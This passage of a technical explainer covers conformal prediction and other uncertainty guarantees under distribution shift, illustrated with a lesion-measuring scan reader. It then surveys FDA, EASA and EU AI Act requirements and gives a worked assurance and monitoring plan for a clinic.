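Estimating the ratios with logistic regression and with random forests gave the same average coverage, but random forests sometimes produced much longer intervals. The test favoured the method because there were only five inputs and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Estimating ratios for whole scans is far harder. Barber and colleagues add that the method has no guarantee if the ratios are wrong, even when no shift has occurred.

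Later theorems extend weighting to more complicated shifts. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers cases where the target inputs depend on the training data, as when researchers use a model to choose their next experiment. *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) states a version for any joint distribution of old and new cases. Computing the weights still requires knowing or estimating that distribution.

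### Weighting by class

Under label shift, Podkopaev and Ramdas instead weight each held-out case by its class's share of the target data divided by that class's share of the source data. The new patient's class is unknown, so they try each label in turn and give the patient that label's weight, which means each label has its own limit.

If the class shares are known, the prediction set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. If developers estimate the shares from unlabelled target data, such as with the adjusted count, the guarantee holds only as the samples become very large. In simulations with three classes and on wine quality data, uncorrected sets contained the true class too rarely. Weighting with the true shares brought coverage close to the target, and weighting with estimated shares did slightly worse on the wine data.

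Developers can avoid estimating the shares by calibrating each class separately. Under label shift, a new ill patient is exchangeable with the held-out ill patients, whatever the prevalence. A clinic that refers everyone whose set includes "disease" would then miss at most 10% of ill patients on average. This guarantee on sensitivity doesn't limit false alarms, so precision can still fall sharply when prevalence falls. The prediction sets tend to be larger when the classes are hard to separate, and the held-out set may include too few ill patients if the disease is rare.

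Guarantees for probabilities are weaker. Podkopaev and Ramdas group cases by stated probability and replace that probability with the observed frequency of disease in the group. By their formula, with two classes, ten groups and 90% confidence, the error is at most 1.73/√N, where N is the number of held-out cases in a group. Limiting the error to five percentage points requires about 1,200 cases per group, or 12,000 in total.

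After a label shift, their bound multiplies this limit by twice the ratio of the largest class weight to the smallest. If prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, that ratio is 11, so a limit of five percentage points becomes 110, which guarantees nothing. The actual error can be far smaller. For example, if the true frequency in a group was 50% and the estimate was 55%, correcting for the new prevalence gives 10%, when the right answer is 8.3%.

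### Giving recent cases more weight

A hospital may know that its data drift over time without knowing how. For this situation, Barber and colleagues choose the weights in advance, such as 0.99 for the latest case, 0.99² for the one before and so on. They prove that the loss of coverage is at most

sum over held-out cases of (share of the total weight × effect of swapping that case with the new one).

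Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, measures the effect of a swap. If the cases are independent, the effect of swapping two of them is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions they came from.

If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each case, weights that shrink by 1% with each older case limit the loss of coverage to two percentage points. After a sudden change, such as a new scanner, the loss is at most 37 points after 100 new cases and 5 points after 300. Weighting requires confirmed outcomes for recent patients. It also reduces the effective number of cases, which tends to widen the intervals.

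With equal weights, the same bound applies to ordinary conformal prediction. In the example, the distance between the hospital and the clinic is 0.4. The bound allows a loss of up to 63 points at that distance, but the actual loss is 18 points. The bound is therefore useful mainly for small drifts, and users have to judge the size of the drift themselves.

Their experiments used full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each possible answer instead of setting cases aside. The table compares equal weights with weights that shrink by 1% per case, applied first to the intervals only and then also to model training. Each cell gives coverage and average interval width, and the target coverage was 90%.

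| Data | Equal weights | Weighted intervals | Weighted intervals and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no shift | 90.0%, 3.31 | 90.7%, 3.39 | 90.7%, 3.42 |
| Simulated, two sudden changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |
| Electricity transfers in Australia | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |

Weighting the intervals alone improved coverage by making them wider. Weighting the training as well made the model more accurate on recent data. Its intervals were therefore narrower than the unweighted ones under every shift, and they contained the true value more often. A hospital with enough recent labelled scans may gain more from updating the model than from widening its intervals.

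### Adjusting the error level as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, widen the intervals after each miss and narrow them slightly after each success. Their method changes the miss rate αₜ that it uses to choose the next interval:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ),

where α is the permitted miss rate, missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05. These changes balance if one interval in ten misses.

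In the lesion example, αₜ would have to fall from 10% to about 2% to produce the ±7.6 mm intervals the clinic needs. With this step size, coverage would on average recover from 72% to 85% after roughly 120 patients with confirmed lesion sizes. A larger step would speed up the recovery but make the interval widths fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, over T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ). The proof assumes nothing about the data, so it covers concept shift too. With the values above, the limit is 181/T, which guarantees a share within five percentage points of α after 3,620 cases.

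Useless intervals can satisfy the guarantee. When αₜ falls below 0 the interval becomes infinite, and when it rises above 1 the interval is empty. Nine infinite intervals for every empty one would give exactly 90% coverage. The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular patient or month. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that has bounds over shorter periods and adapts to changes in the speed of the shift.

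Gibbs and Candès applied their method to the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. It performed well on all of them, including the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed intervals failed. Share prices suit the method because the outcome is known the next day. But a clinic that confirms sizes only for patients it refers would adjust its intervals to those patients, and the intervals could still be wrong for the others.

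### Preparing for a shift of limited size

If outcomes arrive too late for such adjustments, developers can choose intervals that limit the share of misses under any shift up to a certain size. Suppose they assume that no combination of scan and true size will become more than five times as common as at the source hospital. The share of misses can then grow at most fivefold, so intervals that miss 2% of true sizes at the source hospital will miss at most 10% elsewhere. In the lesion example, this gives about ±7.6 mm, the same width as before, because hard scans became exactly five times as common.

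The method doesn't require density ratios, and it also covers concept shift if the change stays within the limit. But the hospital gets the wide intervals even if no shift occurs, and the limit of five is a guess. Cauchois and colleagues, as Gibbs and Candès describe, use a broader family of distances to measure the size of the shift, but they must also choose a limit in advance.

Developers can also train the model itself for a limited shift. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions within a chosen distance r of the training data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much worse ordinary and robust models perform than the best possible model in the target conditions. For ordinary training, the bound grows with the distance between source and target. For robust training,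 it grows only with the distance beyond r, but it also includes a penalty that grows with r. If the target is three units away, choosing r = 2 leaves one unit of shift uncovered, while r = 5 covers the whole shift but adds a larger penalty than necessary.

The results favour this approach when developers know the size of a shift but not its direction. Another method, which limits how fast the loss grows with distance, can do better when developers know the direction but greatly underestimate the size. Both methods limit the average loss rather than how often an interval misses.

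### Other losses and generated text

Conformal risk control extends the method from coverage to other losses. Suppose a model outlines lesions, and the loss is the share of a lesion's pixels that the outline leaves out. Developers lower the model's threshold for including a pixel until

(n × average loss on held-out scans + largest possible loss) / (n + 1)

is at most the permitted loss. With 99 scans and a limit of 10%, the average on the held-out scans must be at most 9.1%. The expected loss on a new exchangeable scan is then at most 10%.

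The loss must have an upper limit and never increase as the outline grows. The share of missed pixels meets both conditions. The Dice coefficient doesn't work because it falls again when the outline becomes too large, and squared error in millimetres has no upper limit. A new mix of scans can raise the average loss, just as it can lower coverage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) therefore combines risk control with Barber and colleagues' weights.

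Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) apply the conformal idea to generated text. Software splits each text into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. For a radiology report, the steps would be:

1. In each of 99 held-out reports, experts mark the false claims, and the software records the highest score of any false claim.
2. The 90th smallest of these scores becomes the limit.
3. In a new report, the software removes every claim that does not score above the limit.

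After filtering, at least 90% of new reports should contain no false claims, provided they are exchangeable with the old ones. The filter also removes true claims with low confidence scores, and it can't add findings the model missed. If false claims get high scores, the filter may remove most of the report.

The effect of shift is calculated the same way as for intervals. If the filter leaves a false claim in 5.6% of routine reports and 50% of unusual ones, only 72% of reports will be fully correct at a clinic where half are unusual. Changing the model's instructions could also break the guarantee, since Kim and Kang found in experiments that wording alone can greatly change confidence scores.

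Rankings have no comparable guarantee. AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, so a new patient's rank has no error of its own that developers could compare with the errors for 99 earlier patients. Developers can limit how often highly ranked patients turn out to be healthy, but that guarantee covers which patients are selected, not their order.

Action sequences are also difficult because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one, so the steps are not exchangeable. Whole tasks can be exchangeable if developers treat each task as one case and the tasks come from a stable population. But developers can't use a guarantee for whole tasks to identify the step at which an agent should stop.

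### Withholding uncertain outputs

If the model withholds every hard scan in the lesion example, coverage on the remaining scans is 94.4% at both the hospital and the clinic, but the clinic gets answers for only half its scans. If the uncertainty score picks out only half of the hard scans, the clinic gets answers for 75% of its scans, with 80% coverage. If a new scanner makes the hard scans look easy, the score may pick out none of them, which would return the clinic's coverage to 72%.

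A model that makes decisions can abstain when its predicted probability is close to the threshold. A model that predicts numbers can abstain when its interval is wide, when the predictions in an ensemble differ widely, or when an image is unlike those it was trained on. Gustafsson and colleagues' rule of abstaining on such images restored interval coverage on synthetic data but hardly helped on heart scans.

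Developers can also limit the error rate among answered cases. If 100 held-out decisions score above a fixed confidence threshold and none is wrong, the error rate above that threshold is below 3% with 95% confidence. The calculation requires that these cases played no part in choosing the threshold, and it assumes that future cases come from the same population.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives a much stronger guarantee, which applies to each individual decision. The classifier answers only if all the rules in a chosen class that perfectly fit the training data agree. Suppose the correct rule refers every lesion above some fixed size. In the training data, the largest lesion that needed no referral was 5 mm and the smallest that needed one was 9 mm. The cut-off must lie between these sizes, so the classifier can decide safely below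 5 mm and above 9 mm, and it abstains in between.

These decisions stay correct for any mix of patients, but a clinic where most lesions measure 5 to 9 mm would get few answers. Balcan and colleagues also handle errors in the inputs. A reading of 10 mm is 1 mm inside the safe range, so the decision stays correct if the measurement error is less than 1 mm. The guarantee requires that the true rule belong to the chosen class and, in its basic form, that the training labels contain no mistakes. It also fails if a new guideline changes the rule.

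### When the uncertainty score itself shifts

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the condition under which raising a confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the answered cases. Predictions in any confidence band must be, on average, no more accurate than those above the band. The condition held in a test that sorted 10,000 hospital stays into 12 care pathways. Accuracy was 35% over all the stays, 86% for the 8% with confidence above 0.6, and 99% for the 0.9% with confidence above 0.95. Even without a deliberate shift, reaching 86% accuracy meant withholding predictions for 92% of stays.

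Doku studied shift with MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted ratings for new users, new films or a later period. The main confidence signal was the number of past ratings for the user, the film or both. The table gives the root mean squared error of the predictions that remain after withholding the least confident ones.

| Test ratings | Confidence signal | None withheld | 10% withheld | 25% withheld |
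|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Past ratings of the film | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| New films | Past ratings by the user | 1.068 | 1.063 | 1.062 |
| Later period | Past ratings of both | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later period | How recent the ratings were | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Later period | Agreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |
| Later period | Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |

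Withholding predictions helped with new users and slightly with new films, where the main problem was missing data. In the later period, withholding 25% of predictions based on the number of past ratings left the remaining predictions with a higher error than the full set. Doku attributes this to a change in tastes, which a long history of ratings does not protect against. Choosing which predictions to withhold by agreement among models worked better, but withholding 25% reduced the error by only 2%.

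Doku also trained a classifier to predict which of the model's ratings would have large errors, defined as errors larger than 95% of those on the training data.

| Test ratings | Share of large errors, training | Share of large errors, test | AUC, training | AUC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 5.0% | 14.0% | 0.711 | 0.624 |
| New users | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.708 | 0.613 |
| New films | 5.0% | 15.8% | 0.701 | 0.606 |

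The classifier lost 41% to 47% of its advantage over guessing. If its scores follow normal distributions, withholding the 20% of cases with the highest predicted risk would catch about 46% of large errors at an AUC of 0.71 but only about a third at 0.62. Withholding cases at random would catch 20%.

Shift may not explain the whole fall. The training figures come from ratings that the model and the classifier had learned from, so both would probably have done worse on any new ratings. A test on new ratings from the same users, films and period would have shown how much of the fall was due to shift. The result is still a reason not to choose an abstention rule by its performance on training data.

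Adjusting the threshold can't repair a score that puts cases in the wrong order. If a shift lowers every confidence value by ten points, a lower threshold restores the old rule, but no threshold can separate reliable outputs from unreliable ones when the shift gives high confidence to the wrong cases. Doku updated the thresholds on four successive blocks of ratings and found no benefit. Nearly all of the apparent harm came from the first block, when there was no earlier data to learn from, and the updates made almost no difference in the other three. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for failure under drift comes mainly from this dataset.

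### Guarantees by output type

The table uses a 90% target where a method needs one. Every method that uses held-out cases also assumes that the recorded outcomes of those cases are correct.

| Output | Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Separate calibration for each class | At most 10% of ill patients missed, on average | Ill patients' scans look the same as before |
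| Decision | Answer only if all fitting rules agree | Every answered decision is right | The true rule is in the chosen class and stays the same |
| Decision | Abstention below a tested threshold | A limit on the error rate among answered cases | Same population, separate cases for the test |
| Class | Label set weighted by class | True class in the set at least 90% of the time | Label shift, known class shares |
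| Probability | Observed frequency in each group | A limit on the error of the group's probability | Many held-out cases; after label shift, known class shares and a small change |
| Number | Split conformal interval | At least 90% coverage, on average | Exchangeability |
| Number | Interval weighted by density ratio | At least 90% coverage in the target conditions | Covariate shift, known density ratios, overlapping inputs |
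| Number | Interval with more weight on recent cases | 90% coverage minus a bounded loss | Small drift, recent outcomes |
| Number | Online adjustment of the error level | Share of misses approaches 10% over time | An outcome for every case; nothing about the shift |
| Number | Interval for a bounded shift | At least 90% coverage | The shift stays within the chosen limit |
| Outline of a lesion | Conformal risk control | Average share of missed pixels within a limit | Exchangeability, a bounded loss that never rises as the outline grows |
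| Text | Claim filtering | No false claim in at least 90% of texts | Exchangeability |
| Ranking | None comparable | Limits on false selections at most, not on the order | |
| Action sequence | None for single steps | Limits for whole tasks at most | Exchangeable tasks |

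## Standards and approval in regulated uses

Each guarantee in the table above holds only under its assumptions, and a hospital needs a reason to believe that its own patients and scanners meet them. A test result, such as 90% sensitivity on stored scans, is not enough, so assurance adds a stated range of operating conditions, a performance claim for each output within that range, evidence for each claim, and monitoring that detects when the system leaves the range. In medicine and aviation, an authority reviews much of this before allowing a product into use.

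### Stating the operating conditions

A system's operational design domain is the range of conditions it is designed to operate in. Developers of self-driving cars usually describe it with scenarios, such as turning across traffic in the rain. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues propose that aviation instead define it through data, as a set of explicit parameters.

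For the scan reader, the parameters might be ages from 18 to 85, three named scanner models, image slices up to 1.5 mm thick and lesions from 3 to 20 mm. Software can check the first three for every scan, but it can't check lesion size directly because that is what the model estimates. If the model estimates a 30 mm lesion at 18 mm, the scan appears to be within the range.

A range for each parameter also gives little information about combinations of values. Four age groups, three scanners, four slice thicknesses and five lesion sizes make 240 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 lesions averages about four per combination and probably has none for many of them. A claim for the whole range therefore assumes that the model doesn't fail badly on untested combinations.

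### Measurement standards

The international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 covers how to measure the performance of classifiers, but not of models that predict numbers (regression). Its planned successor, ISO/IEC DIS 4213, adds regression, clustering (sorting cases into groups without labels) and recommendation. The draft, registered on 29 May 2026, is in the enquiry phase, in which national standards bodies comment and vote (ISO/IEC, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, dates the draft's edition July 2026 (*ISO/IEC DIS 4213*, 2026).

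According to its one-sentence public abstract, the document "specifies methodologies for measuring the performance of AI models" for the four tasks. The abstract does not mention distribution shift, generated text or action sequences. A common measurement method would still help buyers compare products, but two vendors could follow it exactly and report results from patients unlike the buyer's.

### How the FDA treats different outputs

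The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates measured values from decisions. Its guidance is nonbinding, so developers may propose another approach. The table shows where the scan reader's outputs would probably fall.

| Output | FDA category | Main evidence in the two guidance documents below |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion size | Quantitative imaging | Bias, precision and uncertainty over the operating range |
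| Marks on possible lesions | Computer-assisted detection | Sensitivity and false marks at each threshold |
| Probability of disease | Computer-assisted diagnosis | Outside both |
| Order of review | Computer-assisted triage | Outside both |
| Referral recommendation | Computer-assisted diagnosis | Outside both |

The FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022) covers measured values. A value counts as quantitative only if differences between values are meaningful, as they are for millimetres, which excludes classifiers and ordered grades. The guidance would cover software that measures how far a blood vessel has narrowed, but not the use of that measurement to estimate the probability of a heart attack.

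The FDA gives "bias less than 10%" for lesions from 3 to 20 mm as an example of a claim, which developers could test on phantoms, objects of known size made for scanning. Checking the bias at each size would reveal errors that an overall average hides. The model in the earlier example, which moves every reading a fifth of the way towards 14 mm, has no average bias at the source hospital, but it overestimates 3 mm lesions by 2.2 mm, or 73%, and exceeds the 10% limit for every lesion smaller than about 9 mm. Under label shift, the bias at each true size stays the same, so this result would also hold at the cancer centre.

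A limit on bias allows large random errors if they cancel out. The FDA therefore also wants developers to report uncertainty, in the units of the measurement where possible and over the whole operating range. It warns that tests under controlled conditions will probably understate the uncertainty in clinical use. It recommends more thorough validation for software whose values users cannot correct, because a gross error may go unnoticed.

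In its 2022 guidance on computer-assisted detection, the FDA asks for the sensitivity of software that marks suspicious areas, and its number of false marks, "at each device operating point" (each threshold), with confidence intervals. The guidance does not cover software that measures a tumour already found or gives the likelihood of disease.

Developers may add extra ill patients to the test set, but under the guidance they should report false-mark rates separately for ill and healthy patients. Suppose the software makes 0.3 false marks per scan of an ill patient and 0.1 per scan of a healthy one. The expected average is 0.2 in a test set where half the patients are ill, but 0.102 in a clinic where 1% are ill. With the separate rates, anyone can correct the average for this label shift.

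The guidance also recommends testing how scanners and scanning protocols affect the results. Such a test could have warned of the problem Kelly and colleagues described in London, since the system already flagged more women on the newer scanner in the old data. The guidance further recommends limiting how often developers reuse test cases, because repeated use can tune a model to them, and suggests retiring images from outdated equipment.

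### Planned updates

A new threshold or a refitted probability curve can repair some effects of a shift, but it also changes a product that the FDA has already reviewed. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets developers have such changes reviewed in advance by submitting a plan that describes the intended modifications, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely impact. Developers can then make the changes in the plan without a new marketing submission for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission and that the guidance includes a flowchart for identifying them.

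A plan for the scan reader could allow a separate threshold for each scanner model, which Blum and colleagues' results suggest some devices need. It could also require a minimum number of confirmed cases, a test on cases not used to choose the threshold, and an estimate of the change in referrals. US regulations also include a device type for software that produces measured values and has such a plan, which the eCFR lists as *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*.

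### Aviation and the European Union

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, organizes its machine-learning guidance by activity rather than by output. Its four parts are trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors, and the mitigation of remaining safety risks. Developers have to define the operating conditions for both the machine-learning component and the aircraft system around it. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for the industry, chose to develop a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for the process of building and certifying such products.

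The EU's AI Act applies across industries. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their environment. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no numerical limits. It also doesn't distinguish a decision from a measured value, so a provider could state a sensitivity for referral and a mean error in millimetres for lesion size. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

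### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

The National Academies compare 97% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety-critical systems commonly have to meet. The 97% appears to count an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses, which would make the real gap even wider.

Testing alone can't establish very low error rates. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a billion, developers would need about three billion test cases without an error. Engineers instead combine components, for example by adding radar to a camera. If the camera misses 3% of pedestrians and the radar independently misses 1%, both miss only 0.03%. But a shift that affects several components at once can remove most of this benefit. Suppose heavy snow on one day in 100 makes each sensor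 miss half of pedestrians. The overall share that both miss then rises to 0.28%, about nine times as high, even if their errors are independent on any given day.

The National Academies conclude that machine-learning components need a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions. An average over one test set doesn't provide this. In the earlier example, a developer stating an error rate for every clinic where up to half the scans are hard would have to state 17.5%, not the source hospital's 10%. The National Academies also want benchmark datasets that divide a task into scenarios and give the severity of harm in each, so that developers can try to keep risk below a limit across a range of scenario mixes. They warn that a single model built to withstand every mix may be so cautious that it performs badly.

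Formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically, is far from ready to support approval in regulated uses. The National Academies report that researchers test these methods mainly on small image datasets, and that a change such as different weather often can't be described as a simple disturbance of the pixels. Developers also have standard ways to express uncertainty about a class or a single number, but for the location, shape and volume of a tumour together, they still choose and calibrate a representation case by case.

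Reliability here means good performance under expected conditions, robustness means good performance under slightly different ones, and resilience means the ability to perform or recover under conditions that nobody predicted. Machine-learning research has concentrated on reliability, has begun to study robustness and has largely ignored resilience. It also tends to evaluate the model alone rather than the whole system in use, which in a clinic includes the radiologist who takes over when the model fails.

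### An assurance plan for the scan reader

Suppose a clinic examines 500 patients a week and 10% of them have the disease. The developers believe that the referral decisions have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and that the intervals for lesion size have 90% coverage. The table gives a separate plan for each output, with invented limits.

| | Lesion size | Probability of disease | Referral |
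|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Bias below 10% at each size from 3 to 20 mm; coverage of at least 85% | Disease in 7% to 13% of patients given a probability of about 10% | Sensitivity of at least 85%, specificity of at least 93% |
| Test | Phantoms of several sizes; 280 measured lesions per scanner | About 900 of the clinic's own patients with probabilities near 10% | 280 ill and 910 healthy patients per scanner |
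| Alarm | A 10 mm phantom, scanned weekly, reads below 9 or above 11 mm | Estimated prevalence leaves the range from 7% to 13% | Share referred over eight weeks leaves the range from 11.9% to 15.1% |
| Fallback | A radiologist measures the lesion | The software hides the probability but keeps the order of review | A radiologist reads every scan and decides |

The claims are slightly weaker than the developers believe they could be, because a test can't prove a figure that the model only just reaches. With these sample sizes, the model has about an 80% chance of passing each of the coverage, probability, sensitivity and specificity tests if the developers are right. A model exactly at the limit of a claim would pass the test for that claim only about 5% of the time.

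Referrals and probabilities need to be tested on different sets of patients. The referral test can include extra ill patients from other hospitals, as long as their scans look like the clinic's. Without these extra patients, finding 280 ill patients would take about 2,800 scans per scanner. The probability test must use the clinic's own mix of patients or correct for the difference, because adding ill patients would make correct probabilities look too low.

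The probability and referral claims also need different operating conditions. If prevalence fell to 5% through pure label shift, a stated probability of 10% would correspond to a true probability of about 5%, so the probability claim would no longer hold. The referral claims would still hold, although precision would fall from 67% to 49%. The clinic should therefore withdraw the probabilities but could keep the referrals if the extra checking is acceptable.

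An alarm is a reason to investigate, since a fall in referrals could mean that fewer patients are ill or that more ill patients are being missed. An alarm on one output should also prompt checks on the others. If the phantom measurement is 2 mm too high, the same scanner fault may have changed the disease scores, so the clinic should check the referrals as well.

The fallback requires enough staff to read all 500 scans each week. At five minutes per scan, that takes about 42 hours, roughly the work of one full-time radiologist. A clinic that cut that post after buying the model can no longer carry out the fallback in its plan.

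### Shifts that nobody listed

A list of operating conditions covers only the changes that its developers thought of. They may list scanner models and patient ages but forget the contrast agent, a substance injected to make tissue more visible. The National Academies acknowledge that software meant to detect unfamiliar inputs has the same problem. Its validity depends on the training data varying in every important way that new cases might differ, and nobody can check that before deployment. If every training scan used the same contrast agent, the network may never have learned features that would reveal a new one.

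Monitoring and fallback are often proposed as ways to limit the harm from a shift that nobody predicted, but patients can be harmed before the monitoring detects it. Suppose a new contrast agent lowers sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The share of patients referred falls from 13.5% to 10.5%, and the eight-week total triggers the alarm after about four weeks. By then, the model has missed about 60 more ill patients than it would have before the change, or 15 a week. A scanner model missing from the list does much less harm, because the software can reject its first scan.

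The revised guideline from the earlier examples triggers none of these alarms, because it changes neither the scans nor the outputs. Suppose the clinic also confirms the diagnoses of 200 random patients each quarter and investigates if the model was wrong about 29 or more. If the guideline raises the error rate from 10% to 16%, each quarterly sample has about a 75% chance of prompting an investigation. False alarms would occur about once every 40 quarters if the error rate stayed at 10%.

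Monitoring therefore partly answers the objection. It replaces the claim that no unlisted shift will occur with a claim about how much harm one could do before someone notices, and 60 missed patients may be too many. The clinic can shorten the delay by confirming more diagnoses, though this costs more. Monitoring also works better when outcomes are known sooner. As the National Academies point out, a self-driving car can compare its predictions of other vehicles' paths with what they did a few seconds later. A clinic's confirmed diagnoses can take months.
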